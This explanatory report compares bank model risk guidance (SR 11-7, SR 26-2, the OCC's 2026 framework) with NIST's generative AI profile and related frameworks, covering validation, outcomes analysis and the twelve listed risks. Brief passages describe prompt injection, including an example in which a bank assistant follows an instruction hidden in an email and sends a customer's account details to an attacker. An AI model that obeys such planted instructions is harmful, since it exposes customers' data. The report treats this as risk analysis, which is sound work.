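# Risk guidance for generative AI systems and how it differs from guidance for predictive models

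## What guidance for predictive models asks for, and why generative models strain it

Risk guidance for AI systems consists of supervisory letters, standards and official frameworks that set out how an organisation should find, measure and limit the harm its models can do. The most developed guidance comes from banking, where supervisors had in mind models that turn data about a borrower or a portfolio into a number the bank could later compare with what happened. Since late 2022, organisations have also widely adopted models that generate text, images and code. Much of the older guidance makes sense for these models too, but some of its central procedures need something to compare an output with, and for a paragraph of text that often doesn't exist.

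A *predictive model* turns input data into an estimate, score or class, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A *generative model* produces new content, such as text, images or code, in response to a prompt. Many generative models are also *general-purpose models*, which can do many tasks and which other organisations use to build their own systems. A *deployment* is a model put to a particular use, with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and users. A bank's customer-service assistant and a hospital's note-taking tool may be two deployments of the same model. A generative model can also be used to predict, as when a bank has one sort complaints into ten categories. The bank can then check the results much as it would check those of any classifier.

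Most of the documents here draw on the same idea of risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The simplest method is to multiply the two, so a 2% chance of losing $10,000 is a risk of $200. NIST does not require multiplication, and many harms can't be measured in money, but an assessor still needs some source for both the probability and the size of the consequences.

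### The bank guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

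The revised guidance is shorter and looser than the 2011 version it replaces, but it keeps the main ideas. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new one has no fixed cycle and sets lower expectations for banks that buy models from vendors, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that stem from poor model risk management. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

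In 2011 the agencies defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to process input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be qualitative, even an expert's opinion, as long as the output was a quantity. In 2026 the agencies kept "quantitative estimates", added the word "complex", and excluded simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A probability of default or the estimated value of a derivative is a quantitative estimate, but a generated letter of apology to a customer doesn't easily count as one. In SR 26-2 the agencies left generative AI out of scope.

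In this tradition, *model risk* has two main sources. A model may be wrong, or people may use a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit, such as applying a model of prime borrowers to a new product for people with no credit history. The agencies call the second case a "misused" model. In debates about generative AI, *misuse* means deliberately using a system to cause harm, such as by writing fraudulent emails. From here on, this report uses the word only in that sense.

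*Model risk management* is the practice of inventorying, validating, monitoring and governing models so that their errors do not cause harm. How much of this work a model needs depends largely on its *materiality*, which the agencies defined in 2026 in terms of exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output influences business decisions, and a bank can often quantify it, for example by the size of the portfolio concerned. Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks above one that does not. A model that estimates losses on a $20 billion mortgage book is material by either measure. For a model that forecasts daily customer visits to a branch, a bank might do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more material. The agencies treat complexity and weak data as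 part of a model's inherent risk, which is separate from materiality.

The agencies' other main idea is *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis of a model by objective experts who can get it changed. In 2011 they said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. The people who validate a model should generally not have built it and should have no stake in whether it passes. They also need authority, because finding a serious fault is not effective challenge if the business uses the model anyway.

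Validation has three parts. The review of *conceptual soundness* covers the developers' assumptions, their choice of variables, and whether their data resemble the bank's own customers. Reviewers also run sensitivity tests. They might raise an applicant's income by 1% and check whether the estimated probability of default changes by a plausible amount, since a large jump would suggest an unstable model. In 2026 the agencies accepted that theory is little help in reviewing some models, and suggested interpretability measures or comparison with other models as more practical.

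*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the bank takes forecasts for a period that the developers did not use to build the model, puts an expected range around them, and checks whether the real outcomes fall inside. If they fall outside, the bank investigates whether the model leaves out something important, whether it has the wrong mathematical form, or whether the miss was due to chance. For forecasts that take years to check, the agencies advised banks in 2011 to add early-warning measures over shorter periods and still carry out the full back-test when the data arrive.

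*Ongoing monitoring* begins when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data still arrive complete, that only approved people can alter the code, and that the bank's products and clients still match those the developers built the model for. They also count overrides, cases in which employees set aside the model's output, because a high rate often means that the model needs rebuilding. Monitoring includes what the agencies call "benchmarking", which is comparing a model's estimates with those of another model or data source. In AI testing, by contrast, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule.

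These parts support one another, but only outcomes analysis compares the model's forecasts with what actually happened outside the bank. The forecasts can be wrong even when every reviewer has approved the model's design and every data feed runs cleanly.

### The NIST framework

NIST wrote its framework for organisations of any kind, and following it is voluntary. It also takes in a wider class of harms than the bank guidance, including harm to individuals, communities and the environment as well as to the organisation's finances. NIST divides the work into four functions:

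- *Govern* covers the organisation itself: its policies, who answers for what, staff training, an inventory of AI systems and a plan for retiring them. It runs through the other three functions.
- *Map* is the study of context. Staff write down what a system is for, who will use it, which laws apply and whom it could hurt, and should end up knowing enough for an initial decision on whether to go ahead.
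- *Measure* is testing, before deployment and regularly afterwards, under conditions similar to those of real use. Organisations should also document the risks that they cannot measure.
- *Manage* is what the organisation does with the results. It ranks the risks, decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and keeps the means to shut down a system that behaves in ways its intended use does not allow for.

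A bank validator would recognise most of this, but NIST was more open than the bank supervisors had been in 2011 about how weak the available measurements were. NIST calls for "objective, repeatable, or scalable" testing processes under Measure, but it also reports a lack of consensus on robust ways to measure risk and warns that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. Its definition of an AI system gives predictions, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. The definition does not mention written content, though its wording allows for it. NIST acknowledged in an appendix that guidance published before 2023 could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI", and it later issued a separate profile on them.

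These agencies' newer documents may say "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones say "artificial intelligence". An executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to make this change. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order applies to websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. The order takes its definition of SI from the existing legal definition of AI, so both terms cover the same technologies. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), for example, is a framework for examiners who look at how banks use ordinary AI. Usage is still mixed, though, and NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified the day after the order, lists the AI Risk Management Framework under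 its old name. Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so this report uses the clearer term, "AI", even where an agency writes "SI".

### Ten thousand loans and ten thousand conversations

Suppose a bank's credit model assigns each of 10,000 new loans a probability of default over the next year. The probabilities add up to 400 expected defaults, a rate of 4%. A year later, 520 of the loans have defaulted, which is 120, or 30%, more than the model predicted.

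The bank can also check whether chance explains the gap. If every loan carried the same 4% risk and borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the standard deviation of the total would be √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20. The count would then fall between roughly 360 and 440 in 95 years out of 100. The actual count of 520 is about six standard deviations above the forecast of 400. Real borrowers do not default independently, since a recession hits many of them at once, so a careful validator would use a wider range and look at the state of the economy before blaming the model. Reviewers can disagree about the cause of the gap and still agree that 520 loans defaulted. At an average loss of $8,000 per default, the 120 defaults above the forecast amount to $960,000.

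Suppose the same bank runs a chat assistant that holds 10,000 conversations with customers in a year. At the end of the year, no event has shown how many of its answers were wrong. Some customers complained, but one who received a confident, false answer about a fee may never have found out. To count the wrong answers, the bank must first define an error and then have a *grader*, a person or program that judges outputs, apply the definition.

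Suppose one grader reads a random sample of 500 conversations, counts only false statements of fact, and finds errors in 10. That is 2%, or about 200 of the full 10,000 conversations. A second grader reads the same 500 but also counts claims with no support in the bank's own documents and answers that omit a charge the customer needed to know about. This grader finds errors in 30, or 6%, which implies about 600 conversations. Allowing for sampling error, the first rate is somewhere between 1% and 3% and the second between 4% and 8%. Reading all 10,000 conversations would remove the sampling error, but the two rates would still differ because the graders count different things as errors.

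Part of what the graders were looking for is what practitioners call *hallucination*, which is content that is false or unsupported but stated as fact. NIST prefers the word confabulation. The same difficulty is greater with *harmful content*, which is output that is itself injurious or unlawful, such as a threat or encouragement of self-harm, because someone has to decide when a blunt remark becomes a threat.

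"Default" needs a definition too. A bank might count a loan as being in default once a payment is 90 days late, and a 60-day rule would give a different total. But the bank can set the rule before it makes the loans, then use its payment records to apply the rule to every loan without anyone having to interpret them. Credit data also have gaps, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. And some generated content can be checked against a clear result later, as when a program passes or fails its tests. So predictive and generative models differ in degree in how easily their outputs can be checked, though the difference is large for a chat assistant that answers open questions.

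It also affects both parts of the risk. For the loans, the bank can estimate the probability of default and the cost of each default from its own records. For the assistant, the probability of an error depends on how the grader defines an error, and the consequences range from none to a customer missing a mortgage payment because the assistant gave the wrong date.

### What the guidance takes for granted

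The bank guidance suits the credit model so well because of several features of the model that a chat assistant may lack.

Sensitivity tests for predictive models depend on a bounded output. A probability of default lies between 0 and 1, and a validator can say in advance what a reasonable change in it would look like. If a customer rewords a question to a chat assistant and the answer comes back in different words, the validator has no scale for measuring how much the answer changed. Two answers may share nearly every word and differ in the one that matters, such as "refundable" instead of "non-refundable". Testers also cannot find the limits of a generative model's behaviour by feeding it the highest and lowest inputs, because prompts have no highest and lowest.

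The credit model also has a known purpose. The agencies say developers should begin with a clear statement of purpose. The choice of data and tests follows from that statement, as does half of the judgement on materiality. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot write a detailed one, because most of the uses do not exist yet. The bank can and should write one for its own assistant, but customers may ignore it and ask a tool set up to explain account fees whether they should sell their shares. In SR 26-2, the agencies advise extra analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. With a chat assistant, that extension can happen in the middle of a conversation, without anyone at the bank deciding on it.

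Outcomes analysis needs an observable outcome, and NIST recognised in its framework that for AI systems the "ground truth" may not exist or may not be available. Where a model relies on expert judgement, the agencies also value outcomes analysis as a way to find out how good that judgement is. With the chat assistant, expert judgement is itself the test of the model, and no later event shows whether that judgement was right. If the developer and the validator disagree about whether an answer was acceptable, they may have no better way to settle it than by seniority.

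A validator also assumes that the model under review is the one the bank will use next month. The bank usually decides when a predictive model changes, and in 2011 the agencies advised banks to run the old and new versions side by side against real outcomes. A company that offers a generative model over the internet may update it on its own schedule. The bank's staff may also reword the assistant's instructions or add documents to its sources, and either change can alter the answers. Many generative models select words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text even when nothing has changed.

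Finally, effective challenge works best when the validator can reach the model's developer. The validator of an in-house credit model can ask its developer why a variable is there, read the code and insist on a change. But few banks train their own large generative models. SR 26-2 acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data and methodology as proprietary, but maintains that the principles still apply and that the bank should develop an understanding of the product. This is hard when the model has billions of parameters and the bank is one customer among thousands. NIST also notes that a developer and a deployer may measure risk differently, and that the deployer may not see that its own use carries risks the developer never considered.

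Some predictive models lack these features too. For example, banks have long bought credit scores whose formulas they cannot inspect. Some generative systems, meanwhile, have some of these features. A bank that runs an openly available generative model on its own servers can freeze the version. A bank that uses a generative model only to route emails to four departments has a short list of possible outputs and can soon find out whether each email went to the right place. An open-ended assistant built on someone else's general-purpose model tends to lack all of these features.

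Without an outcome to check against, users of an assessment must rely much more on the assessment itself, and on whether anyone else would reach the same result. *Repeatability* is agreement between results when the same assessor repeats the same test on the same system. *Reproducibility* is agreement between results when a different assessor carries out the same test on the same system. *Transfer* is whether a result obtained for one deployment holds for another deployment of the same model. The first two are easy to establish for the credit model, because anyone with the loan file will count 520 defaults. Another bank can check whether the model's accuracy transfers to its customers by back-testing the model on its own loans. For the chat assistant, all three are open questions that need evidence.

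Regulators, standards bodies and researchers disagree about what guidance for generative systems should look like, and four views stand out. The first is that generative AI brings risks of its own, and guidance should list them separately and attach actions to each. The second is that model risk management already contains the right disciplines, and organisations should extend it to generative models instead of starting again. The third, which concentrates on misuse, is that assessors should examine the general-purpose model itself, because any dangerous ability it has can reappear in any system built on it. The fourth is that risk depends on who uses a system and for what, so assessors have to examine each deployment in context.

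## The case for a separate list of generative AI risks

The case for a separate list is that generative models can produce kinds of harmful output that predictive models can't. A generative model may write something obscene, copy a chapter of a novel or explain how to make a nerve agent. A credit model produces a number such as 0.04, which may be too low or unfair to the applicant. A validator who has spent ten years on default models has had no reason to look for the harms specific to generative models, and the bank supervisors wrote mainly about wrong estimates and models used outside their purpose.

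NIST's 2023 framework is broader, since it tells an organisation to work out whom a system could hurt, but the organisation still has to think of the harms itself. Suppose a hospital buys a note-taking tool and holds a meeting to map the risks. The doctors will probably ask about wrong doses. They are less likely to ask whether the tool would follow an instruction hidden in a referral letter, or whether its maker had the right to use its training data. With a list, they would consider both questions even if they had never had either problem. The hospital would also know to ask security staff about hidden instructions and lawyers about training data. If other hospitals used the same names for the risks, they could compare incidents.

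The argument also covers old risks that generative models have increased. Fraudsters wrote convincing emails long before 2022, but a good one took time, and now a thousand personalised versions cost almost nothing to produce. If risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, a familiar risk can move from the bottom of an organisation's ranking to the top as it becomes more likely or more harmful, and a team that relies on its old ranking would miss the change.

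### NIST's generative AI profile

The best-known official version of this view is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, often cited as NIST AI 600-1. NIST released it in July 2024 to carry out an executive order by President Biden.

A NIST *profile* applies the general framework to a specific setting, application or technology, based on the user's requirements, resources and tolerance for risk. A profile could cover hiring, for example. The generative AI profile is "cross-sectoral" because organisations in every industry use generative models. It supplements the 2023 framework, and NIST encourages organisations to keep applying the general actions alongside the new ones.

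NIST listed only risks that were "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI and had some empirical evidence behind them in 2024. It left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. It did not specify which of the twelve risks are unique to generative AI and which are exacerbated by it, so the reader has to infer this from the descriptions.

### The twelve risks

NIST lists the risks alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate how important they are or what they have in common. This section groups them by subject.

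Two entries concern false output. *Confabulation* is NIST's name for hallucination. NIST attributes it to the way language models predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training data, which often produces a true sentence but doesn't guarantee one. The term also covers output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. People disagree about whether such errors can be measured the way a credit model's can. *Information integrity* concerns the public's ability to tell fact from fiction, and covers both accidental falsehoods and deliberate disinformation. For example, a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online and briefly pushed down the stock market.

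Harmful output accounts for three more:

- *Dangerous, violent or hateful content* includes threats, incitement and encouragement of self-harm or crime. NIST points to studies in which people told chatbots about mental health problems and reacted badly to unhelpful replies.
- *Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content* is mainly about sexual images of children and intimate images of adults made without their consent. Investigators had found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in common training datasets, and NIST warns that capable models can generate such images even after training on clean data.
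- *Harmful bias or homogenization* covers discrimination, stereotypes and output that is too uniform. When users asked image generators for pictures of CEOs, doctors, lawyers and judges, the results underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities. Because many products share a few underlying models, a flaw in one model can spread to all the products built on it.

Another pair of risks is largely about misuse. *CBRN information or capabilities* refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NIST is concerned that a person with no scientific training could use a model to gather and interpret knowledge that is public but hard to use. The studies it cited in 2024 found that language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine. Those studies tested models that are now more than two years old, and assessors today use newer tests of *uplift*, meaning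 how much more a person can do with a model than with their other resources. *Information security* is on the list because a model can help attackers find and exploit software flaws and is also a new target for them. In *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker plants instructions in material that an assistant will read. Researchers have used this method to steal private data.

NIST's *data privacy* entry covers models that repeat personal information from their training data, which researchers have made language models do. It also covers models that combine scattered facts to correctly infer something a person never disclosed. The *intellectual property* entry covers unauthorised copying and the exposure of trade secrets. For example, a model that has memorised a passage of a copyrighted book may reproduce it for a user.

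*Value chain and component integration* is the supply-chain risk. Developers assemble generative systems from datasets, models and software that other organisations made, and a fault in any of them can affect the finished system. NIST gives the example of common test datasets with wrong labels. A company that uses scores on such a dataset to choose a model may choose the wrong one.

The last two risks don't fit any of these groups. *Human-AI configuration* covers how people relate to a system, since they may trust it too much, avoid it when it would help, or become emotionally attached to it. *Environmental impacts* come from the energy used to train and run the models. NIST repeats an estimate that training one language model emits as much carbon as 300 return flights between New York and San Francisco. That figure comes from a 2019 calculation for an automated search through many model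 designs, so it greatly overstates the emissions from an ordinary training run of that model. The better evidence for putting this risk on a list specific to generative AI is a study in which generative tasks, such as summarising a text, used more energy than classifying texts.

### From a risk to its actions

After the descriptions, NIST provides tables of just over 200 suggested actions. Each action has a code that links it to the 2023 framework and tags for the risks it addresses. For example, the bank with the chat assistant can look up the actions tagged for supply-chain risk, since it depends on a model that another company built.

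The description gives three reasons for the bank to worry more about this supplier than about the vendor of an ordinary credit score. The training data may be too large for people to vet. Large models are so difficult to train that many products reuse the same few. And when an assistant built from many components goes wrong, the bank may be unable to tell which one caused the problem. NIST says that traditional AI systems carry this risk too, but that it is greater for generative ones for these reasons.

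The bank then looks for the risk's tag in the tables. Many of the relevant actions are under Govern 6.1, the part of the framework about third parties. NIST suggests there that the bank list every outside organisation with access to its content, keep a list of approved providers, and assess each supplier for the intended use. The bank should also extend its vendor checks to intellectual property, privacy and security, and include products with embedded generative models. It can look up its vendors in public incident databases. NIST also suggests recording which underlying model and version a system uses (Govern 1.6, on inventories) and identifying fallbacks in case the bank has come to rely too heavily on outside data (Govern 6.2).

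For the chat assistant, this might produce a one-page entry with the vendor's name, the model version, the documents the assistant can read, and a plan to send customers to human staff if the vendor withdraws the model. This entry is useful, and the bank might not have written it without the guidance. But NIST does not specify how deeply the bank should examine the vendor or which findings should stop the purchase.

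The tags are also not fully reliable. Eight of the ten actions under Govern 6.1 carry the supply-chain tag. The other two are to write contracts that set quality and security standards, and to include clauses that let the organisation evaluate a provider's processes. A bank that searched by the tag would miss both, even though the right to evaluate a provider's processes may be what it needs most. Another action, on acceptable-use policies, carries a tag for "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve risks.

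### Other ways of separating the two kinds of AI

NIST also separates predictive from generative AI in its work on security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which provides NIST's standard vocabulary for deliberate attacks on AI systems, treats them as two broad classes. Predictive AI still dominated industrial applications, according to a summary by the OECD (2026), an intergovernmental economic organisation.

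The attacks on predictive and generative systems overlap a great deal. NIST summarises the attacks on predictive systems as evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, which involve fooling a model, corrupting it and extracting information from it. For generative systems it gives the same three and adds misuse, because an attacker may want to use the system's own abilities against other people, which a credit-scoring model offers little scope to do.

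On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition, with comments open until 18 December. It focuses on *agents*, systems that can act as well as write, such as by running code or sending messages. The draft has a separate index of attacks on agents beside its general index (NIST, 2026). Twenty months after the 2025 edition, one category for all generative systems no longer seemed enough.

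NIST is dividing its planned security controls along similar lines. It publishes a large catalogue of controls for government computer systems, such as limits on who may log in and rules for keeping records. A *control overlay* is a selection from that catalogue, adapted to one technology or use. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for five cases: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI systems. In 2026, an unsigned reference page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, listed the generative and agent overlays as unscheduled but expected in the second half of the year.

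The overlays are organised by use, whereas the profile is organised by risk. Someone who runs a predictive model would find the relevant controls together in one overlay. Someone who runs a simple text summariser has to go through the profile's twelve risks and decide which ones matter.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which the authority set up to promote AI testing, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* in May 2024. They already had a framework for traditional AI, last updated in 2020, and judged that generative AI had strengthened old risks and introduced new ones. NIST's reasoning was similar, but they organised the new document around nine areas of work: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, research on safety and alignment,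 and AI for the public good.

The difference matters most where a problem involves several organisations. On accountability, the Singaporean framework proposes dividing responsibility by how much control each party has, as cloud computing companies and their customers already do. A model's developer would be responsible for some problems and the bank that deploys it for others. NIST's list is better for discovering problems, and Singapore's framework makes it easier to see who should act on them, but neither gives the bank a numerical target.

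### Problems with the list

The twelve entries are of different kinds. Supply-chain opacity is a cause, a wrong diagnosis that follows from confabulation is a harm, and privacy is an interest that many events can damage. NIST acknowledges this and explains that it named each risk after its outcome, object or source. In a footnote, it suggests sorting the risks into malfunctions, malicious use and effects on society, a scheme based partly on a British-led international report. Data privacy appears under all three headings. Human-AI configuration comes under malicious use, though NIST's description is mostly about people who trust a system too much or too little.

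When risk categories overlap, adding up the risks can count the same loss more than once. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and a bank's assistant, which uses an email tool from an outside supplier, sends the attacker a customer's account details. The event belongs under information security, data privacy and the supply chain. If the bank estimates a 1% chance of this happening each year and a cost of $500,000, the expected annual loss is $5,000. A team that scores the event separately under each category and adds the results would record an expected loss of $15,000.

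Several entries on the generative AI list also apply to predictive models. A credit model can discriminate, and bias in lending was a concern long before chatbots. Predictive models can also reveal their training data, which is why privacy attacks appear in both halves of NIST's security taxonomy. The claim that generative AI makes these risks worse is stronger for some parts of them than for others. Generative AI adds the risk of stereotyped images, such as pictures of CEOs, which a credit model doesn't produce. But predictive models already have unequal error rates between groups, and an organisation that keeps separate lists for the two kinds of model may test for these twice by different methods.

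NIST doesn't always apply its standard of evidence consistently. It promised to focus on risks with an empirical basis, but its account of weapons begins with what generative AI may enable "in the future" and cites studies that had found little effect so far. There are good reasons to include a risk with such severe consequences before anyone has demonstrated it, but the same reasoning could have justified including others. NIST mentions effects on the labour market as an example of a risk beyond any single organisation, but the list has no entry for them or for the actions of agents, which NIST's security specialists now treat separately.

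The number of actions attached to a risk does not indicate how important the risk is. In the first five parts of the Govern tables, 13 of the 41 actions are tagged for weapons, three for confabulation, and none for environmental impacts. For a bank's customer-service assistant, confabulation is surely the most pressing of the three. The counts are uneven partly because NIST consulted a public working group with four subjects: governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. Most of the actions address those subjects, and NIST left many parts of the 2023 framework for later.

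The most serious weakness for an assessor is the lack of measures. NIST advises organisations to "establish minimum thresholds for performance" and use them when deciding whether to deploy a system, but doesn't propose any. China's standard for generative AI services does set pass rates for content tests. In the earlier example, one grader found errors in 2% of the assistant's conversations and another, using a wider definition, found them in 6%. A bank that followed NIST's advice would have to choose the definition as well as the acceptable rate. Two banks could follow the advice and reach opposite decisions about the same assistant, and they couldn't tell from the profile which of them was too strict.

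The natural reply is that a list is for finding risks, which are scored later, so overlap does little harm. If three entries lead a team to the same email attack, the team loses a few minutes. It can then describe the attack once, attach all three labels and make one estimate of its cost. Missing an attack altogether could cost the bank $500,000. Bias also affects credit models, but that is little reason to leave it off the list, since a team reviewing a chat assistant still needs to consider it.

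NIST's description of the risks as a "lens" supports this reading. NIST expects organisations to choose actions that suit their systems and roles, and it cites the "generally immature state" of AI measurement as its reason for not going further. Without good measurements, a threshold set in 2024 might have looked precise but been wrong. NIST takes the same approach in its Playbook, which offers suggestions for each part of the 2023 framework. Users may take as many or as few suggestions as they like, and NIST says the Playbook is not a checklist.

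The reply convincingly answers the complaints about overlap, but not those about omissions, because people who have a list may stop looking for risks when they reach the end of it. It also depends on the claim that teams reviewing a system with the twelve risks would find more real problems than teams using only the 2023 framework. This could be tested, but NIST reports no such trial. Even by the reply's own account, an organisation that has identified a risk has to look elsewhere for a way to judge its size. This makes the profile less useful to an assessor whose results others must be able to reproduce.

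### The revision of the framework

A government can also remove risks from a list it has written. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, though NIST kept the profile available. On 23 July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for NIST to remove the 2023 framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, describes this as a recommended policy action, while NIST describes it as one of several tasks the plan gave it.

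The instruction mentions the framework but not the profile. If NIST applied it to both, the most obvious change would be to the entry on information integrity, because it explicitly covers misinformation. The effect on the other entries is harder to predict. The entry on environmental impacts is about energy use and carbon emissions, and NIST would have to decide whether those count as references to climate change. The entry on bias is mostly about discrimination and unequal performance, which anti-discrimination law covers regardless of what NIST writes.

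NIST's own pages consistently describe its *AI Risk Management Framework* as under revision, although secondary websites contradict one another about how far the revision has got. In June 2026, the framework's page carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised" and still offered the 2024 generative profile. In August, NIST described a revised version as in progress and planned to update the Playbook only after finishing the framework. NIST had also released a concept note on 7 April 2026 for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water. The note is a plan for a profile and doesn't change the existing documents.

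As of December 2026, the 2023 framework and the 2024 profile appear to be current, with all twelve risks still included. An organisation that uses them now should record which version it followed, because a later assessor may use a different list.

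## The case for extending existing model risk management

NIST's list can help a bank notice a risk, but the bank still has to judge how large the risk is. Large banks already have model owners, validators and auditors who do that for their other models. The case for extending model risk management is that the same people should assess generative AI, because it changes the risks a bank already manages and doesn't create a new kind. US bank supervisors seemed to reject this idea in April 2026 and accept it in November.

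### From the exclusion to the framework

SR 26-2, the guidance issued in April 2026, covers predictive AI models. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies added that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover. So a bank with a chat assistant still had to manage the assistant's risks, but had little guidance from its supervisors on how to do it.

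American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that bankers have been left to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. It cites a report by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so almost any number of lawsuits in 2025 would have been a large percentage increase. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks were still obliged to face the risks, even if the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance.

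Banks did have some federal material to work with. In February the Treasury had issued an AI lexicon and a risk management framework for financial services, the first two of six planned resources, according to Kuehner-Hebert (2026) in *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) says examiners were still asking banks of every size how they govern the AI systems that the agencies had excluded. CIMCON sells risk management software, so it has an interest in banks taking those questions seriously.

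In September the state regulators' umbrella group published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The guide also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Many of these banks are far below the $30 billion in assets at which the federal agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most.

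On 4 November the OCC issued a framework instructing its examiners not to treat AI as a "separate and distinct risk category". The framework does not require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. A footnote connects it to the April guidance, whose principles apply only to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The OCC considers the new framework "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems.

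The two documents conflict less than they first appear to. In April the agencies decided which systems their validation guidance was ready to cover, and the OCC's November decision was about how to classify losses from the other systems. A chat assistant can be too new for settled validation guidance and still cause an ordinary compliance failure. But the OCC also suggested in November that some model risk principles may be useful for generative AI, which is close to what the agencies had declined to say seven months earlier.

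The OCC issued the framework alone, so there is still no joint federal position. In April the agencies also promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, but by early December there was no clear sign that they had done so. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the exclusion.

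### Why keep the existing categories

The OCC reasons that AI can introduce, amplify or modify risks that banks already classify as operational, compliance or credit risk. Suppose a bank's AI assistant tells 400 customers that a transfer is free, and the bank then charges each of them $25, so it owes $10,000 in refunds. An employee with an outdated fee sheet could have caused the same loss, and the compliance department already knows how to log the complaints, look for other affected customers and pay them back. A separate AI risk office would need its own copy of those records, and the two departments would have to agree on which was in charge.

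If a hospital's note-taking tool records 50 milligrams instead of 5, it may cause a medication error, and the hospital's pharmacists know which drugs make that mistake dangerous. They may know very little about language models, but the hospital can bring in a technical specialist to explain the tool more easily than it can teach a software team which doses are lethal.

Existing departments also have the authority that effective challenge requires, which a new AI committee may take years to acquire. Harker (2026) makes a similar case about supervision in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

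A bank can lose sight of a common cause, however, when it divides the consequences among existing categories. If six departments each build an assistant on the same vendor's model, each might record a small risk in its own category, yet one faulty update from the vendor could make all six assistants fail at once. In SR 26-2 the agencies recommend assessing predictive models together as well as individually, because models may share assumptions, data or methods. The OCC says its AI framework may help to trace how risk spreads between categories, but it explicitly avoids implying that banks must aggregate their AI risk. The recommendation to assess models together seems the wrong part of the older guidance to relax for generative systems that share a few underlying models.

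### How the OCC framework works

The OCC groups sixteen components into six pillars. For the bank's customer assistant, they would work roughly as follows:

- *Purpose* covers the actions the system may take. The bank might record that the assistant answers questions about accounts, may read the fee schedule, and may not give investment advice.
- *Risk* covers the consequences if an answer or action is unfit for its purpose, such as a customer missing a payment.
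- *Control* covers the means of preventing unsafe or unauthorised actions, from privacy rules and cybersecurity to model risk management.
- *Oversight* establishes who monitors the assistant and who is accountable for it.
- *Resilience* covers how the bank would detect a failure, contain it and keep serving customers in the meantime.
- *Assurance* is the evidence that the controls still work, including tests, records, vendor reviews and internal audit.

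The OCC suggests that banks rank their systems by potential consequences, how much agency the systems are given, and how closely people oversee them, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This departs from SR 26-2, which excludes simple rule-based software from the definition of a model and treats complexity as a source of risk.

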